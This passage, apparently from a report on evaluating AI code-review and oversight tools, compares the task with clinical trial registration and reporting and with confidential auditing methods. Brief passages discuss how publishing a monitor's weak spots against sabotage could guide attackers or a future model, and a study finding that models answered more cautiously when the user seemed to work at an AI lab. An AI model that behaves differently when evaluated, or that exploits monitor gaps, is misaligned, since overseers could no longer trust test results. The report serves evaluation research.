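A harder problem is that the tool can affect work in the group meant to go without it. Reviewers who see its comments on half their work may learn from them, or grow careless with the rest. At OpenAI, many engineers also run the reviewer on their own code before they submit it, so the "unassisted" half would already have had help. Assigning whole teams to one group or the other reduces this problem but leaves fewer independent units to compare.

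If every team is going to get the tool eventually, the company can stagger the rollout. Invented figures for later bugs per 100 changes show how the comparison works:

| | January | April | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that got the tool in February | 10 | 7 | −3 |
| Teams still waiting | 11 | 9 | −2 |

Teams with the tool had three fewer bugs than before, and the waiting teams had two fewer, perhaps because of a better coding model. A plain before-and-after comparison would attribute all three to the tool. Difference-in-differences subtracts the waiting teams' improvement and attributes only one. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. That assumption fails if the most eager teams get the tool first, so the company should choose the order at random.

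He and colleagues used a version of this design to estimate how much AI coding tools raised developers' output. The design worked because developers had started using the tools at different times. They couldn't do the same for AI review, which reached everyone at once. Their estimates of the increase ranged from about 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method. A company should therefore choose its method beforehand or publish the results of several.

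For outsiders to check any of these designs, the company would have to publish the following counts for each group and month:

- pull requests opened and merged, by size and by whether a person or a model wrote the code
- pull requests that the tool reviewed, and those on which it commented
- findings at each grade of severity, and how many of them developers fixed, declined, marked incorrect or left unmarked
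- pull requests on which a person commented, which a person approved in silence, or which no person reviewed
- later reversals and bug fixes, with the length of the follow-up and the rule for tracing a fix to the original change

Some of this is already easy to collect. In August 2026, GitHub (2026) began letting developers who close a Copilot comment choose "Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect" as the reason. The line about approvals has become more important because administrators can now authorise Copilot to approve changes itself (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). A count of approvals may therefore include some that no person gave.

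### What outsiders can see in public projects

Outsiders can do research without waiting for companies, since millions of pull requests are public. Much of this research uses AIDev, a dataset of pull requests by AI coding agents. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare pull requests that only bots had commented on with those that only people had commented on.

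| | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only bots commented (281) | 45.2% | 34.9% | 19.9% |
| Only people commented (1,176) | 68.4% | 21.6% | 10.0% |

They conclude that AI reviewers can't replace people. That may be true, but the comparison doesn't establish it.

Maintainers usually comment on changes they want, while an unwanted change may get only automatic comments until somebody closes it. A lack of human interest could then explain both the bot-only review and the failure to merge. The study also covers only pull requests that drew comments but no formal approval, dismissal or request for changes, because bot-only reviews never had those outcomes. This restriction removed 653 pull requests, all with some human involvement. A low merge rate isn't necessarily bad, since a reviewer who exposes a fatal flaw also lowers it.

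Another difficulty is that "bots" covers very different software. Of the 98 bot-only pull requests that closed without merging, 36 involved GitHub's security scanner, more than any other tool, including Copilot. The scanner looks for known vulnerabilities and isn't designed for general code review.

Chowdhury and colleagues blame noisy comments for the abandoned changes. They measured noise by counting comments with keywords for serious problems such as crashes, security holes and poor architecture, then checking the matches by hand. By this measure, at most 30% of the comments were useful in 60% of the abandoned bot-only changes. But the keyword search could miss a comment like "this loop skips the last item", which describes a real bug. They also didn't apply the measure to the 127 bot-only changes that merged, and if those were just as noisy, noise doesn't explain the difference.

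The May 2026 study *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* shows that the share of AI-written pull requests without a recorded review depends heavily on which projects are included. Across all projects in the study, most AI-written pull requests had no recorded review. In projects where the data also included human-written pull requests, 28.9% of the AI-written ones had no recorded review, compared with 34.5% of the human-written ones. People took part in reviewing the two groups about equally often, at 30.1% and 30.8%.

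About 26% of human comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. A company that counts every human comment as a review would include these instructions. The remaining comments aren't all scrutiny either, because the study's category for human review includes "thanks" and "lgtm" (short for "looks good to me").

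The study also counts pull requests that people approved without a comment as unreviewed. At the company that He and colleagues examined, that rule would have cut the measured rate of human review in the final months from 68% to about 21%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* counts formal reviews in AI developers' public projects, including those without comments. It does find a lower review rate for AI-written changes, typically by about eight percentage points.

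Disagreements like this are common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that studies using AIDev have reached opposite conclusions about whether AI-written changes are larger, are accepted more often or take more effort to review, depending on which agents and projects the studies include.

A staggered comparison would help here as well. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) applied one to public projects that had adopted AI coding agents, matching each with up to three others that used the same programming language and had a similar history of activity. Researchers could do the same for AI reviewers, using the bot's first comment as each project's adoption date and tracking reversals and bug fixes in both groups. They still couldn't see whether anyone had read the code before approving it, or in which projects developers had privately run an AI reviewer before submitting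 their work.

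## Registration and reporting rules from clinical trials

Even when a company designs its test well, outsiders need to know whether it chose its headline measure before or after seeing the results. A company that measures a tool's effect on recall, precision, reviewing time, confidence and other outcomes will often find that at least one improved. Medical researchers can also choose among many measures when they test a treatment, and clinical trials have developed rules to limit that freedom.

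### Unpublished trials and switched outcomes

An outcome is something a trial measures to judge a treatment, such as the share of patients alive after a year. Researchers can mislead readers by leaving an unfavourable trial unpublished. They can also switch outcomes without disclosing the change, which means publishing different outcomes from the ones they planned.

Suppose a company tests a useless tool, and each outcome has a 5% chance of looking like a success by luck. If it measures ten independent outcomes, the chance of at least one false success is:

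1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

If a study of a useless tool measures 20 independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. Outcomes from one study are usually correlated, which lowers this figure, but a reader who sees only the successful outcome will assume it is 5%. The same calculation applies to unpublished trials. A company that runs ten separate tests of a useless tool, with one outcome each, has a 40% chance of getting at least one positive result to publish.

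*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) measured how often switching happens in medicine. It compared the reports of all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015 with the plans the researchers had made before each trial began. The reports correctly presented 76% of the 97 primary (main) outcomes in the plans and included 55% of the 818 secondary outcomes. They also contained 365 new outcomes that the researchers hadn't declared as new, an average of more than five per trial. Discrepancies in 58 of the 67 trials needed correcting.

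Goldacre and colleagues counted a change as correct if the report declared it, because researchers often have good reasons to change an outcome. They didn't judge motives or whether a switch had misled anyone, so the count doesn't show how many trials reached a wrong conclusion. An earlier review that they cite found eight studies of the effect of switching, and in half the trials the switches favoured statistically significant results.

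The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of them, and two journals rejected every letter they received. All five journals had publicly endorsed the reporting rules that the trials broke.

### What trial researchers have to disclose

Before enrolling anyone in a clinical trial, researchers should enter the trial and its planned outcomes in a public register such as ClinicalTrials.gov, which dates the entry and keeps earlier versions. Laws in the United States and many other places require registration, though the US deadline is 21 days after the first participant enrols. The register shows that a trial exists even if nobody publishes its results, and lets outsiders compare the planned outcomes with the published ones, as Goldacre and colleagues did.

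A register entry is short, so researchers also write a protocol, which describes the trial in full, and a statistical analysis plan, which fixes the calculations. If the outcome is defined only as "accuracy", without such a plan, researchers can still choose whether to average over all ratings or over people, and whether to include people who dropped out. In the DeepMind fact-checking study, a rule about which ratings to count removed nearly half of them. The rule may have been in place from the start, and a dated plan would have shown whether it was.

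Most trials name a single primary outcome. Researchers choose the number of participants based on that outcome, and readers judge the trial mainly by it. Researchers can report as many secondary outcomes as they like, but success on one of them doesn't make up for failure on the primary outcome.

Many journals expect the report of a finished trial to follow CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), a checklist that dates from 1996. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current version, which has 30 items. It requires researchers to give the trial's registration number, say where readers can find the protocol and analysis plan, and list important changes made after the trial began, including any unplanned outcomes. For yes-or-no outcomes, they should give the effect in both absolute and relative terms, because a relative figure such as "46%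 fewer errors" doesn't show how many errors were avoided.

The report should also include a flow diagram that counts the participants in each group at every stage, from assignment to analysis, and gives the reasons for any losses. Dropouts can make a useless tool appear to work. Suppose a company gives such a tool to 50 reviewers, of whom 38 each catch 60% of bugs and 12 each catch 40%. Their average is about 55%. If the 12 weaker reviewers find the tool annoying and quit, the average of those who remain is 60%, and the tool seems to have added about five points. A flow diagram would show that 12 people had left the group using the tool.

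CONSORT treats harms separately from benefits. Researchers have to explain how they defined and looked for harms, then report all of them for each group. Otherwise a trial could measure benefits carefully but record harms only when patients complained.

A badly designed trial can satisfy all of these reporting rules. Hopewell and colleagues warn against using the checklist to grade a trial's quality.

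### Extra items for trials of AI

Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, introduced CONSORT-AI, an extension that adds 14 reporting items for medical trials involving AI. It covers several details that matter just as much for an oversight tool.

Researchers should name the version of the AI they tested and say whether it changed during the trial. They should describe what the AI produced, how people used that output to reach a decision, and what training and expertise those people had. For example, if the AI gives a percentage, the report should state what percentage led a doctor to act. Researchers should also report any analysis of the AI's errors, or explain why they did none, and say whether outsiders can access the AI.

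Another item concerns data that the AI can't handle, such as a blurred scan. The equivalent in code review might be a pull request too long for the tool to read. If a company drops these inputs from the test without reporting it, the tool will look better in the test than it is in use, so the flow diagram for an AI trial should count excluded inputs as well as excluded people.

### How well researchers follow the rules

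Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024), in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions with the CONSORT-AI*, checked 65 trials of medical AI against the full CONSORT-AI checklist. The median trial met 90% of the items, but the missing items were often the ones an outsider would need most.

| Item | Trials that satisfied it |
|---|---|
| How the AI's output contributed to decisions | 100% |
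| Analysis of the AI's errors, or a reason for having none | 77% |
| Whether outsiders can get the AI or its code | 42% |
| Where to find the full protocol | 31% |
| Which version of the AI the trial used | 20% |

Martindale and colleagues found that only 10 of the 65 reports mentioned using CONSORT-AI, and only 3 of the 52 journals involved required or recommended it. Trials in journals that required the general CONSORT checklist satisfied a median of 92% of all items, compared with 82% in journals that required no checklist. Both figures count "not applicable" as satisfying an item. The requirement may have helped, or those journals may attract more careful researchers.

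Liu and colleagues searched ClinicalTrials.gov in May 2019 and found 316 AI trials. Of the 62 that were complete, 7 had published results. Some of the other 55 had probably finished only recently, so we can't assume that all their results were suppressed. But because the trials were registered, anyone can look them up and ask what happened to them, which outsiders can't do with an AI company's unpublished tests of an oversight tool.

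### Mammography: a tool that did well in tests

Medicine also has a close parallel to the oversight tool in computer-aided detection software, which marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, for a radiologist to judge. The FDA approved the first such product, ImageChecker, on June 26, 1998. According to the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record, the radiologist was to read the mammogram first and then check the marks for anything that deserved a second look.

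The evidence came from radiologists and software working on selected sets of mammograms. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves ImageChecker Computer System* reported that radiologists detected almost 88 cancers in 100 with the software, up from about 80.

Everyday screening gave a different picture. Seven mammography facilities in three US states adopted the software between 1998 and 2002, and their results changed as follows:

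| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that radiologists flagged | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Share of healthy women they flagged | 9.8% | 12.8% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

The rise in the first row could easily be due to chance, because only 156 women screened with the software had cancer. But false alarms rose by far too much for chance to explain. Radiologists called back about 31 more women for every 1,000 mammograms, with almost no change in the number of cancers found.

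*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) addressed two objections that supporters of the software could raise, that these radiologists were new to it and that many mammograms were on film. The study examined 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009, using the software for about four-fifths of them. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it. They correctly cleared 91.6% of healthy women with it and 91.4% without it. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference.

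The 107 radiologists who had worked both with and without the software caught a clearly smaller share of cancers with it, 83.3% against 89.6%. Lehman and colleagues advise caution because this result comes from a subgroup. The study was also observational, so clinics that bought the software may have differed in other ways. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, had raised its payments for the software in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. The software cost over $400 million a year.

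Lehman and colleagues explain the gap between tests and practice partly by how rare cancer is. At best, the software would help a radiologist find one extra cancer in every 1,000 women. It would also place 2,000 to 4,000 false marks, and the radiologist would have to dismiss nearly all of them while still acting on the mark that mattered. Testing on cases selected to include many cancers hides this problem. They also cite earlier evidence of over-reliance, in which radiologists were more likely to overlook a visible growth if the software hadn't marked it.

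The study includes an outcome that a seller could have switched to. Radiologists found 1.2 cases of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts, per 1,000 women with the software and 0.9 without it, a statistically significant difference. A seller could have advertised "a third more early cancers" even though the software improved neither overall detection nor accuracy.

Registration alone wouldn't have prevented this. A perfectly registered test on selected mammograms would have produced the same encouraging result, because the weakness was in the test's setting. A company that registers a test of its oversight tool also has to choose items and an outcome close to the work its claims will cover.

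### MASAI: a newer tool in a registered trial

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested a newer AI reader in a real screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard there. In the other group, the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas.

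The primary outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They correspond to bugs that reach users. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection and workload figures below come from earlier planned analyses, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises.

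| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women (primary outcome) | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | |

This was a non-inferiority trial, so its aim was to show that the AI procedure wasn't much worse than the usual one. The researchers decided in advance that the rate of interval cancers could be at most 20% higher with AI. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The top of that interval is just under the 20% limit, so the trial met its aim. It doesn't show that AI reduced interval cancers, because the difference could be due to chance.

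The result for the share of cancers caught was more impressive and statistically significant, so a team free to choose might have led with it. The named primary outcome helps here because the two results mean different things. With AI, screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 turned up in the interval afterwards. Some of the additional cancers might have surfaced later, and some might never have caused harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the analyses measured overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would have done no harm) or deaths from breast cancer. An oversight tool could likewise find many more bugs while users notice hardly any improvement.

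MASAI doesn't contradict Lehman and colleagues, because it tested a different product and compared it with two radiologists instead of one. The trial also changed how mammograms were assigned to radiologists, so it can't separate the effect of the AI's marks from the effect of its sorting. That hardly matters to a health service deciding whether to adopt the whole procedure, and the saving in radiologists' time is large. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports a three-year trial that began in November and is due to include nearly 700,000 women.

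The trial also shows why the version matters. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* identifies the AI in MASAI as Transpara version 1.7 and compares it with version 2.1. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and version 1.7 gave it to 87.1%. In MASAI, a second radiologist looked only at exams with the top score, so upgrading the software would also change the screening procedure.

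### The same rules for an oversight tool

Most of the medical rules carry over with little change.

| Rule for a clinical trial | Entry for an oversight-tool study |
|---|---|
| Register before enrolling a patient | Register before any reviewer sees a test item |
| Publish the protocol and analysis plan | Publish the sampling of items, the rater protocol, the scoring rules and the calculations |
| Name the primary outcome | Name one measure of the reviewers' judgement, such as the share of serious bugs they catch |
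| Describe the treatment and the comparison | Give the tool's version, settings and display, and the baseline |
| State who knew which treatment a patient had | State whether scorers could tell which reviews had help |
| Count participants at every stage | Count reviewers and items at every stage, with reasons for losses |
| Report harms | Report errors that people catch alone but miss with the tool, false alarms and extra time |
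| Declare changes to the plan | List outcomes and analyses added later, with reasons |

The harms row needs the most thought, because the harm from software that writes comments is not obvious. The main harm is over-reliance, which an average can hide, so the company has to plan to measure it separately.

An entry needn't be long. Here is one for an invented tool called Lantern:

- Question: do engineers catch more serious bugs with Lantern 4.1 than without it?
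- Date: registered on March 1, 2027. Reviewing starts on March 15.
- Tool: version 4.1 with its standard settings. If the model changes during the study, we will analyse later reviews separately.
- Reviewers: 60 contract engineers with at least two years' experience, none of whom has used Lantern.
- Items: 200 pull requests from our own projects, 100 with one known serious bug and 100 that two outside experts judged sound.
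- Procedure: each engineer reviews 20 items, half faulty and half sound, for up to 30 minutes each. A computer picks at random which ten come with Lantern's comments. Nobody sees an item twice.
- Primary outcome: the share of known bugs that engineers describe correctly, as judged by scorers who don't know which reviews had help.
- Secondary outcomes: false alarms on sound items, minutes per review, and the share of bugs that Lantern finds alone.
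- Harm: among bugs that Lantern misses, the share that engineers catch with and without it.
- Size: we expect catch rates of 50% and 62%. Detecting that difference takes about 264 reviews of faulty items per condition, and we plan 300.
- Analysis: the difference in percentage points, with a 95% interval that allows for variation among engineers and among items. We will claim an improvement only if the whole interval is above zero.
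- Exclusions: none. Unfinished reviews count as missed bugs.
- Publication: by September 30, 2027, whatever the result.

If the company announces in September that engineers using Lantern work 20% faster, anyone who looks up the entry will see that time was a secondary outcome and will ask about the bugs.

Readers can also find weaknesses before the study starts. If Lantern misses 40 of the 100 bugs, only about 120 reviews in each condition will involve a bug it missed. The margin of error on the harm measure would be about ±13 percentage points, so a finding of "no significant harm" would be almost no evidence that Lantern is harmless. An outsider who noticed this in March could suggest adding more bugs that Lantern misses. The planned 300 reviews per condition also leave little allowance for the fact that reviews by the same engineer tend to be similar.

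### Registered reports and STREAM

Software engineering researchers already have a stronger form of registration. *Open Science in Software Engineering* (2019) describes the registered report, in which a journal's referees assess the plan before the study begins. If they approve it, the journal accepts the paper in principle and will publish it whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. *Towards an OSF-based Registered Report Template for Software Engineering Controlled Experiments* (2026) divides the process into two stages, the plan and then the report on how the study went. Its template is for controlled experiments, which include most tests of oversight tools.

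Registered reports bring in criticism while a study is still easy to change. A referee who had read a plan for the CriticGPT study might have suggested showing some contractors the "flawless" answers that the tool had flagged without its critiques, to see how much the critiques swayed the contractors who did see them. Acceptance in principle also means that researchers needn't fear a journal will reject a dull result. It can't make a company write up an embarrassing result, although an approved plan with no report to follow it would be conspicuous.

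The nearest thing to CONSORT for AI evaluations is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting evaluations related to chemical and biological weapons. Its three lead authors worked separately from an earlier checklist, noting what recent company reports had left out, and then revised the standard after outside specialists commented on it. A reader gives a report one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies the standard to three companies' model reports from spring 2025, partly to find criteria that developers may have trouble meeting. The reports predate the standard, so they can't show whether companies comply with it.

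A version for oversight tools would need new criteria for reviewers, scorers and baselines. Total scores would also need careful interpretation, because a report that met nine of ten criteria would score 90% even if the missing one was the baseline. The trials that Martindale and colleagues checked had the same problem, as they scored high overall but didn't report a version number.

A reporting standard also applies only to tests that a company chooses to report, so it works best alongside a register, which reveals the unreported ones.

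### Would this work for AI companies?

AI companies may update a tool every month, so registered studies need to be quick to be practical. Writing the entry might take a day or two, most of it spent on decisions that the company has to make anyway. The Lantern study needs at most 600 hours of reviewing, which 60 people could finish in two weeks. MASAI took nearly five years from first enrolment to final results because its researchers had to wait for cancers to appear.

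If a claim names the version tested, as in "Engineers caught 12 points more bugs with Lantern 4.1", it remains true when 4.2 comes out, and customers can see how old the evidence is. A company that wants to make claims about the current version all year could register one standing plan, repeat the test every quarter with new items and publish every result. Medicine has no ready-made rule for tools that learn continuously. Liu and colleagues discussed these tools at length but left them out of CONSORT-AI because there were no real examples in healthcare at the time. They did stress the need to record every change by version.

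Companies should have to register only studies they intend to use to support a public claim. Requiring registration for everything would stifle exploration, because researchers would have to file a form before trying a new prompt. Companies could still run and publish other studies, labeled "exploratory". Under CONSORT, researchers may likewise report unplanned analyses but should identify them as such.

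The label is needed because the best result of an exploration usually overstates how much the tool helps. If a team tries nine useless displays and measures each with a standard error of 2 points, the best of them will appear to help by about 3 points on average. The remedy is to test that display again in a registered study with new people and new items. DeepMind's researchers did something similar when they retested their most successful display with practised raters, and the benefit disappeared.

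No regulator requires AI companies to register such studies, so they would need another reason to do it. Legal requirements helped fill the medical registers, but they didn't stop most of the trials in COMPare from departing from their plans. A small team of outsiders found the departures by spending between one and seven hours on each trial. AI companies could make the same checks possible by registering their studies voluntarily. Large customers could ask for a register number before they accept a company's figures, and journals and conferences could require one from any paper that claims a tool improves human review. Readers can already treat every unregistered claim as exploratory.

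A company could still cheat by running the test in private and registering it only if the result was good, but it would then have to lie about when reviewing began. This is much riskier than choosing a flattering outcome, because an auditor who checked the payment records and server logs would see that the date was false.

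## Checking claims when the data must stay confidential

Few companies will open their payment records and server logs to the public, and some test material must stay private. But companies can easily end up applying a sound reason for withholding one part of a study to all of it. The CriticGPT paper, for example, left out the number of scorers as well as users' questions.

### How far each reason for secrecy reaches

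| Reason | What it can justify withholding | What the company could still publish |
|---|---|---|
| User privacy | Questions, code and conversations from real users | Reviewers' instructions, error definitions, counts, scores without the text |
| Trade secrets | Unreleased code, the tool's weights and prompts | The same, plus a general description of the items |
| Contamination of tests | Items and reference answers that the company will reuse | The same, plus items it has finished with |
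| Help for attackers | Attacks that the tool missed, recall for each kind of attack | Overall results with and without the tool, the number of attacks, the rater protocol in outline |

Text that real people wrote raises privacy concerns. Removing names isn't always enough, since code can contain passwords or mention an employer's unreleased product. A company can avoid much of the problem by testing on code it owns or paying people to write some, though the test code may then look less like everyday work.

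Trade secrecy is easier to overuse as a reason for withholding information. A company has some reason to protect the guidelines raters follow when producing its training data, because competitors also train models with raters. The instructions for a test of an oversight tool reveal much less, since they mostly tell people what counts as a bug, how long they have and whether they may run the code.

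Contamination is a danger for test items. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models. But disclosing how many reviewers took part would do very little to improve a model's test results.

The risk of helping attackers is the broadest reason for confidentiality, especially for tools that monitor AI agents. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of one kind of sabotage and 20% of another. Publishing both figures would show an attacker which kind to try, and a future model might read them in its training data. If four-fifths of the test attacks were of the first kind, the company could publish the overall rate of 80% without revealing the weak spot. But customers most need to know about the weak spot, so somebody outside the company should see the separate figures. Anthropic already publishes some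 overall rates at which its monitors flag synthetic attacks, so at least one company evidently doesn't treat every such figure as dangerous.

None of these reasons justifies withholding the number of items, reviewers, scorers or ties. Withholding the number of people who took part in a test, for example, doesn't protect anyone's privacy.

### What medicine did

Drug companies raised similar objections for years, because trial records describe patients' illnesses and the companies considered their internal reports commercial secrets. The best-known dispute was over Tamiflu (oseltamivir), a flu drug that governments stockpiled in case of a pandemic. Cochrane, a network of researchers who pool the results of medical trials, had concluded that the drug reduced complications such as pneumonia. In 2009 Keiji Hayashi, a Japanese paediatrician, pointed out that this conclusion relied on a paper combining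 ten of the manufacturer's trials, only two of which had been published in journals.

The reviewers, Jefferson and colleagues, asked the manufacturer, Roche, for the missing evidence and eventually got the full study reports, which are far longer than journal articles and include details such as the trial protocols. Their revised review, published in 2014, found that the drug shortened adults' symptoms from about 7 days to 6.3, but found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital. The reports also showed that none of the trials had defined pneumonia, and the drug's apparent benefit against pneumonia wasn't significant in the trials that used a more detailed form to diagnose it.

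The argument continued after researchers gained access to the data. In 2015 Dobson and colleagues, whose funding came indirectly from Roche, analysed records of individual patients and found that, among those with confirmed flu, patients given Tamiflu had fewer complications and hospital admissions. But by then both sides could examine what they disagreed about, such as which patients to count.

Researchers can now get access to some datasets without fighting for years. The Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project and Vivli, a nonprofit, run repositories with controlled access. A researcher submits a proposal and, if it passes review, signs a data use agreement. The researcher then analyses the records, with patients' names removed, in a secure environment and can take away the results but not the records.

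In YODA's first case, Medtronic, which sold a bone-growth product for spinal surgery, handed over its trial data and paid for the work. Yale chose two research groups, which analysed the data separately and reported in 2013. Neither found that the product gave patients a meaningful advantage over an ordinary bone graft. An AI company could deposit its file of reviewers' scores on the same terms, and the repository could turn down competitors who only wanted to study the product.

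### Checks that don't require full release

An AI company also has options that medicine mostly lacks, because outsiders can run the product on new material.

| Arrangement | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Redacted random sample | Whether items and reference answers are sound | Whether the tool helped reviewers |
| Test set held by an outside body | The tool's effect on items the company hasn't seen | Whether the company's own figure was right |
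| Outsiders' own tasks | Whether the benefit appears elsewhere | Whether the company's own figure was right |
| Analysis in a secure environment | Whether the company's data produce its figure | Whether the company supplied all its data |
| Hash published in advance | Whether a file has changed | Whether the file was well chosen |

To produce a redacted sample, the company numbers every item and an outsider picks 200 numbers at random. The company releases those items with private details blacked out, and it must disclose how many it withheld entirely. Outside engineers then check the reference answers in the released items. If the company releases 160 items and the engineers find 8 wrong answers, the error rate looks like 5%. But if all 40 withheld items were wrong too, the rate would be 24%, so withholding too many items makes the check nearly worthless.

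An outside body can go further by collecting the items itself, keeping the reference answers secret and running the test with its own reviewers. The company then can't train its tool on the answers, but it can still enter the test many times. Trask and colleagues cite a company that tried 27 private versions of its model on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, and published the best score. If 27 versions were equally good, the highest score would overstate their quality by about two standard errors on average. The outside body should therefore limit entries and publish every result.

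Outsiders can also test the tool on their own code, so the company doesn't have to share confidential data. The company gives them the version it tested and permission to publish. The outsiders then recruit reviewers and decide at random who gets the tool's help. A study the size of the invented Lantern test, with 600 hours of reviewing, would cost $60,000 in wages at $100 an hour. A poor result wouldn't prove the company's own figure wrong.

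The tool may also behave differently for outsiders. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko describes an experiment in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but varied who the user seemed to be. The effects were small on average, but the models answered more cautiously, and their reasoning was longer and more critical, when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. A critique model with that tendency could look better in its maker's tests than when customers use it.

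When outsiders need the company's own records, they can work in a secure environment like Vivli's. Somebody has to inspect what they take out, because even averages can expose individuals. If 12 reviewers average 70%, and 11 of them average 71%, anyone who sees both averages can calculate that the twelfth scored 59%.

### Sealed tests

Sending secret items to a company's tool normally reveals them to the company. In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced a way round this at Google. ("Double-blind" here means that neither side sees the other's secrets, which is different from its meaning in medicine.) The test runs in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the data centre's operator can't read it. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure:

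1. The evaluator prepares its test items and scoring code, and the company prepares its model.
2. One side starts the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
3. The enclave produces a signed hash, a short fingerprint of the software it is running. Each side compares this with the software it agreed to.
4. Both sides upload their material in encrypted form and approve each other's code. They can black out parts of the code, as long as those parts use only approved functions that can't send data out.
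5. The enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever side they agreed should have it.

AVERI, an AI auditing institute, used the system to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on MLCommons prompts that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used its own prompts. OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the software, had helped Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute try the idea in 2024, but only with public material (*PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*).

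The signed hash is useful only if someone can match it to software they have inspected. Ideally, anyone could rebuild the software from public code and get the same hash. That wasn't possible in the pilot, because some of Google's code for running the model stayed closed and outsiders couldn't reproduce the individual builds of the operating system. Google's own service also signed and verified the enclave's report. Trask and colleagues disclose these limits, and AVERI knew about the closed code and accepted it. The guarantee also assumes that the cloud provider and the chip maker won't collude, and here the cloud provider was the company being tested.

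*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a more open system, in which anyone can rebuild and inspect the whole test environment. But the researchers used the system to run a small public model, Llama-3.1-8B, which lost some accuracy when they compressed it to save memory.

Enclaves would need to be adapted for oversight tools, because reviewers have to read the items. The enclave could run the tool on secret code and release the tool's comments only to the evaluator, whose reviewers would then work with or without them. The pilot already included the hardest step, since AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the model's outputs themselves. This setup would suit a tool like CriticGPT, which writes its comments beforehand. If people chatted with the tool instead, every question would have to pass through the enclave. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at under 5% and found that the main obstacles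 were legal agreements and code review.

### What a hash published in advance proves

A company can also use a hash to commit itself to a file without showing it to anyone. Before the test, it puts the items, the reference answers and the analysis plan into one file and runs the file through a standard function such as SHA-256, which turns any file into a 64-character string. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string. The company publishes the string with a date, and after the test it shows the file to an auditor, who repeats the calculation. If the strings match, the company hasn't altered the file since that date.

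A matching hash doesn't show that the test was any good, because a task set made up entirely of easy bugs would match too. A company could also publish hashes for ten task sets and later reveal only the one on which its tool did best, so readers need to know how many it published. The hash of a short file can also give away its contents. If a file contained only a whole-number percentage, anyone could hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matched. Adding a long random string to the file before hashing it prevents this.

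It is more useful to hash each item separately, with its own random string. Suppose a company publishes 1,000 hashes, and an outsider then chooses 50 at random for it to open. If 100 of the 1,000 reference answers are wrong, the chance that the sample contains none of them is about:

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%

The company can't correct the chosen items first, because the corrected items would no longer match their hashes. The other 950 items stay secret and usable.

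### Auditors inside the companies

Few of these arrangements can detect whether a company has hidden whole tests. Detecting that requires an audit. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies, but stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | What auditors do | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Run their own tests and mostly trust the company's statements | Differences between documents and practice |
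| 2 | Months, $1 million or more | Rerun a sample of internal tests, examine logs, interview staff | Problems outside the sample, careful fraud |
| 3 | Several years, several million dollars a year | Inspect any record and monitor continuously | Very sophisticated deception |
| 4 | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Verify hardware and make unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

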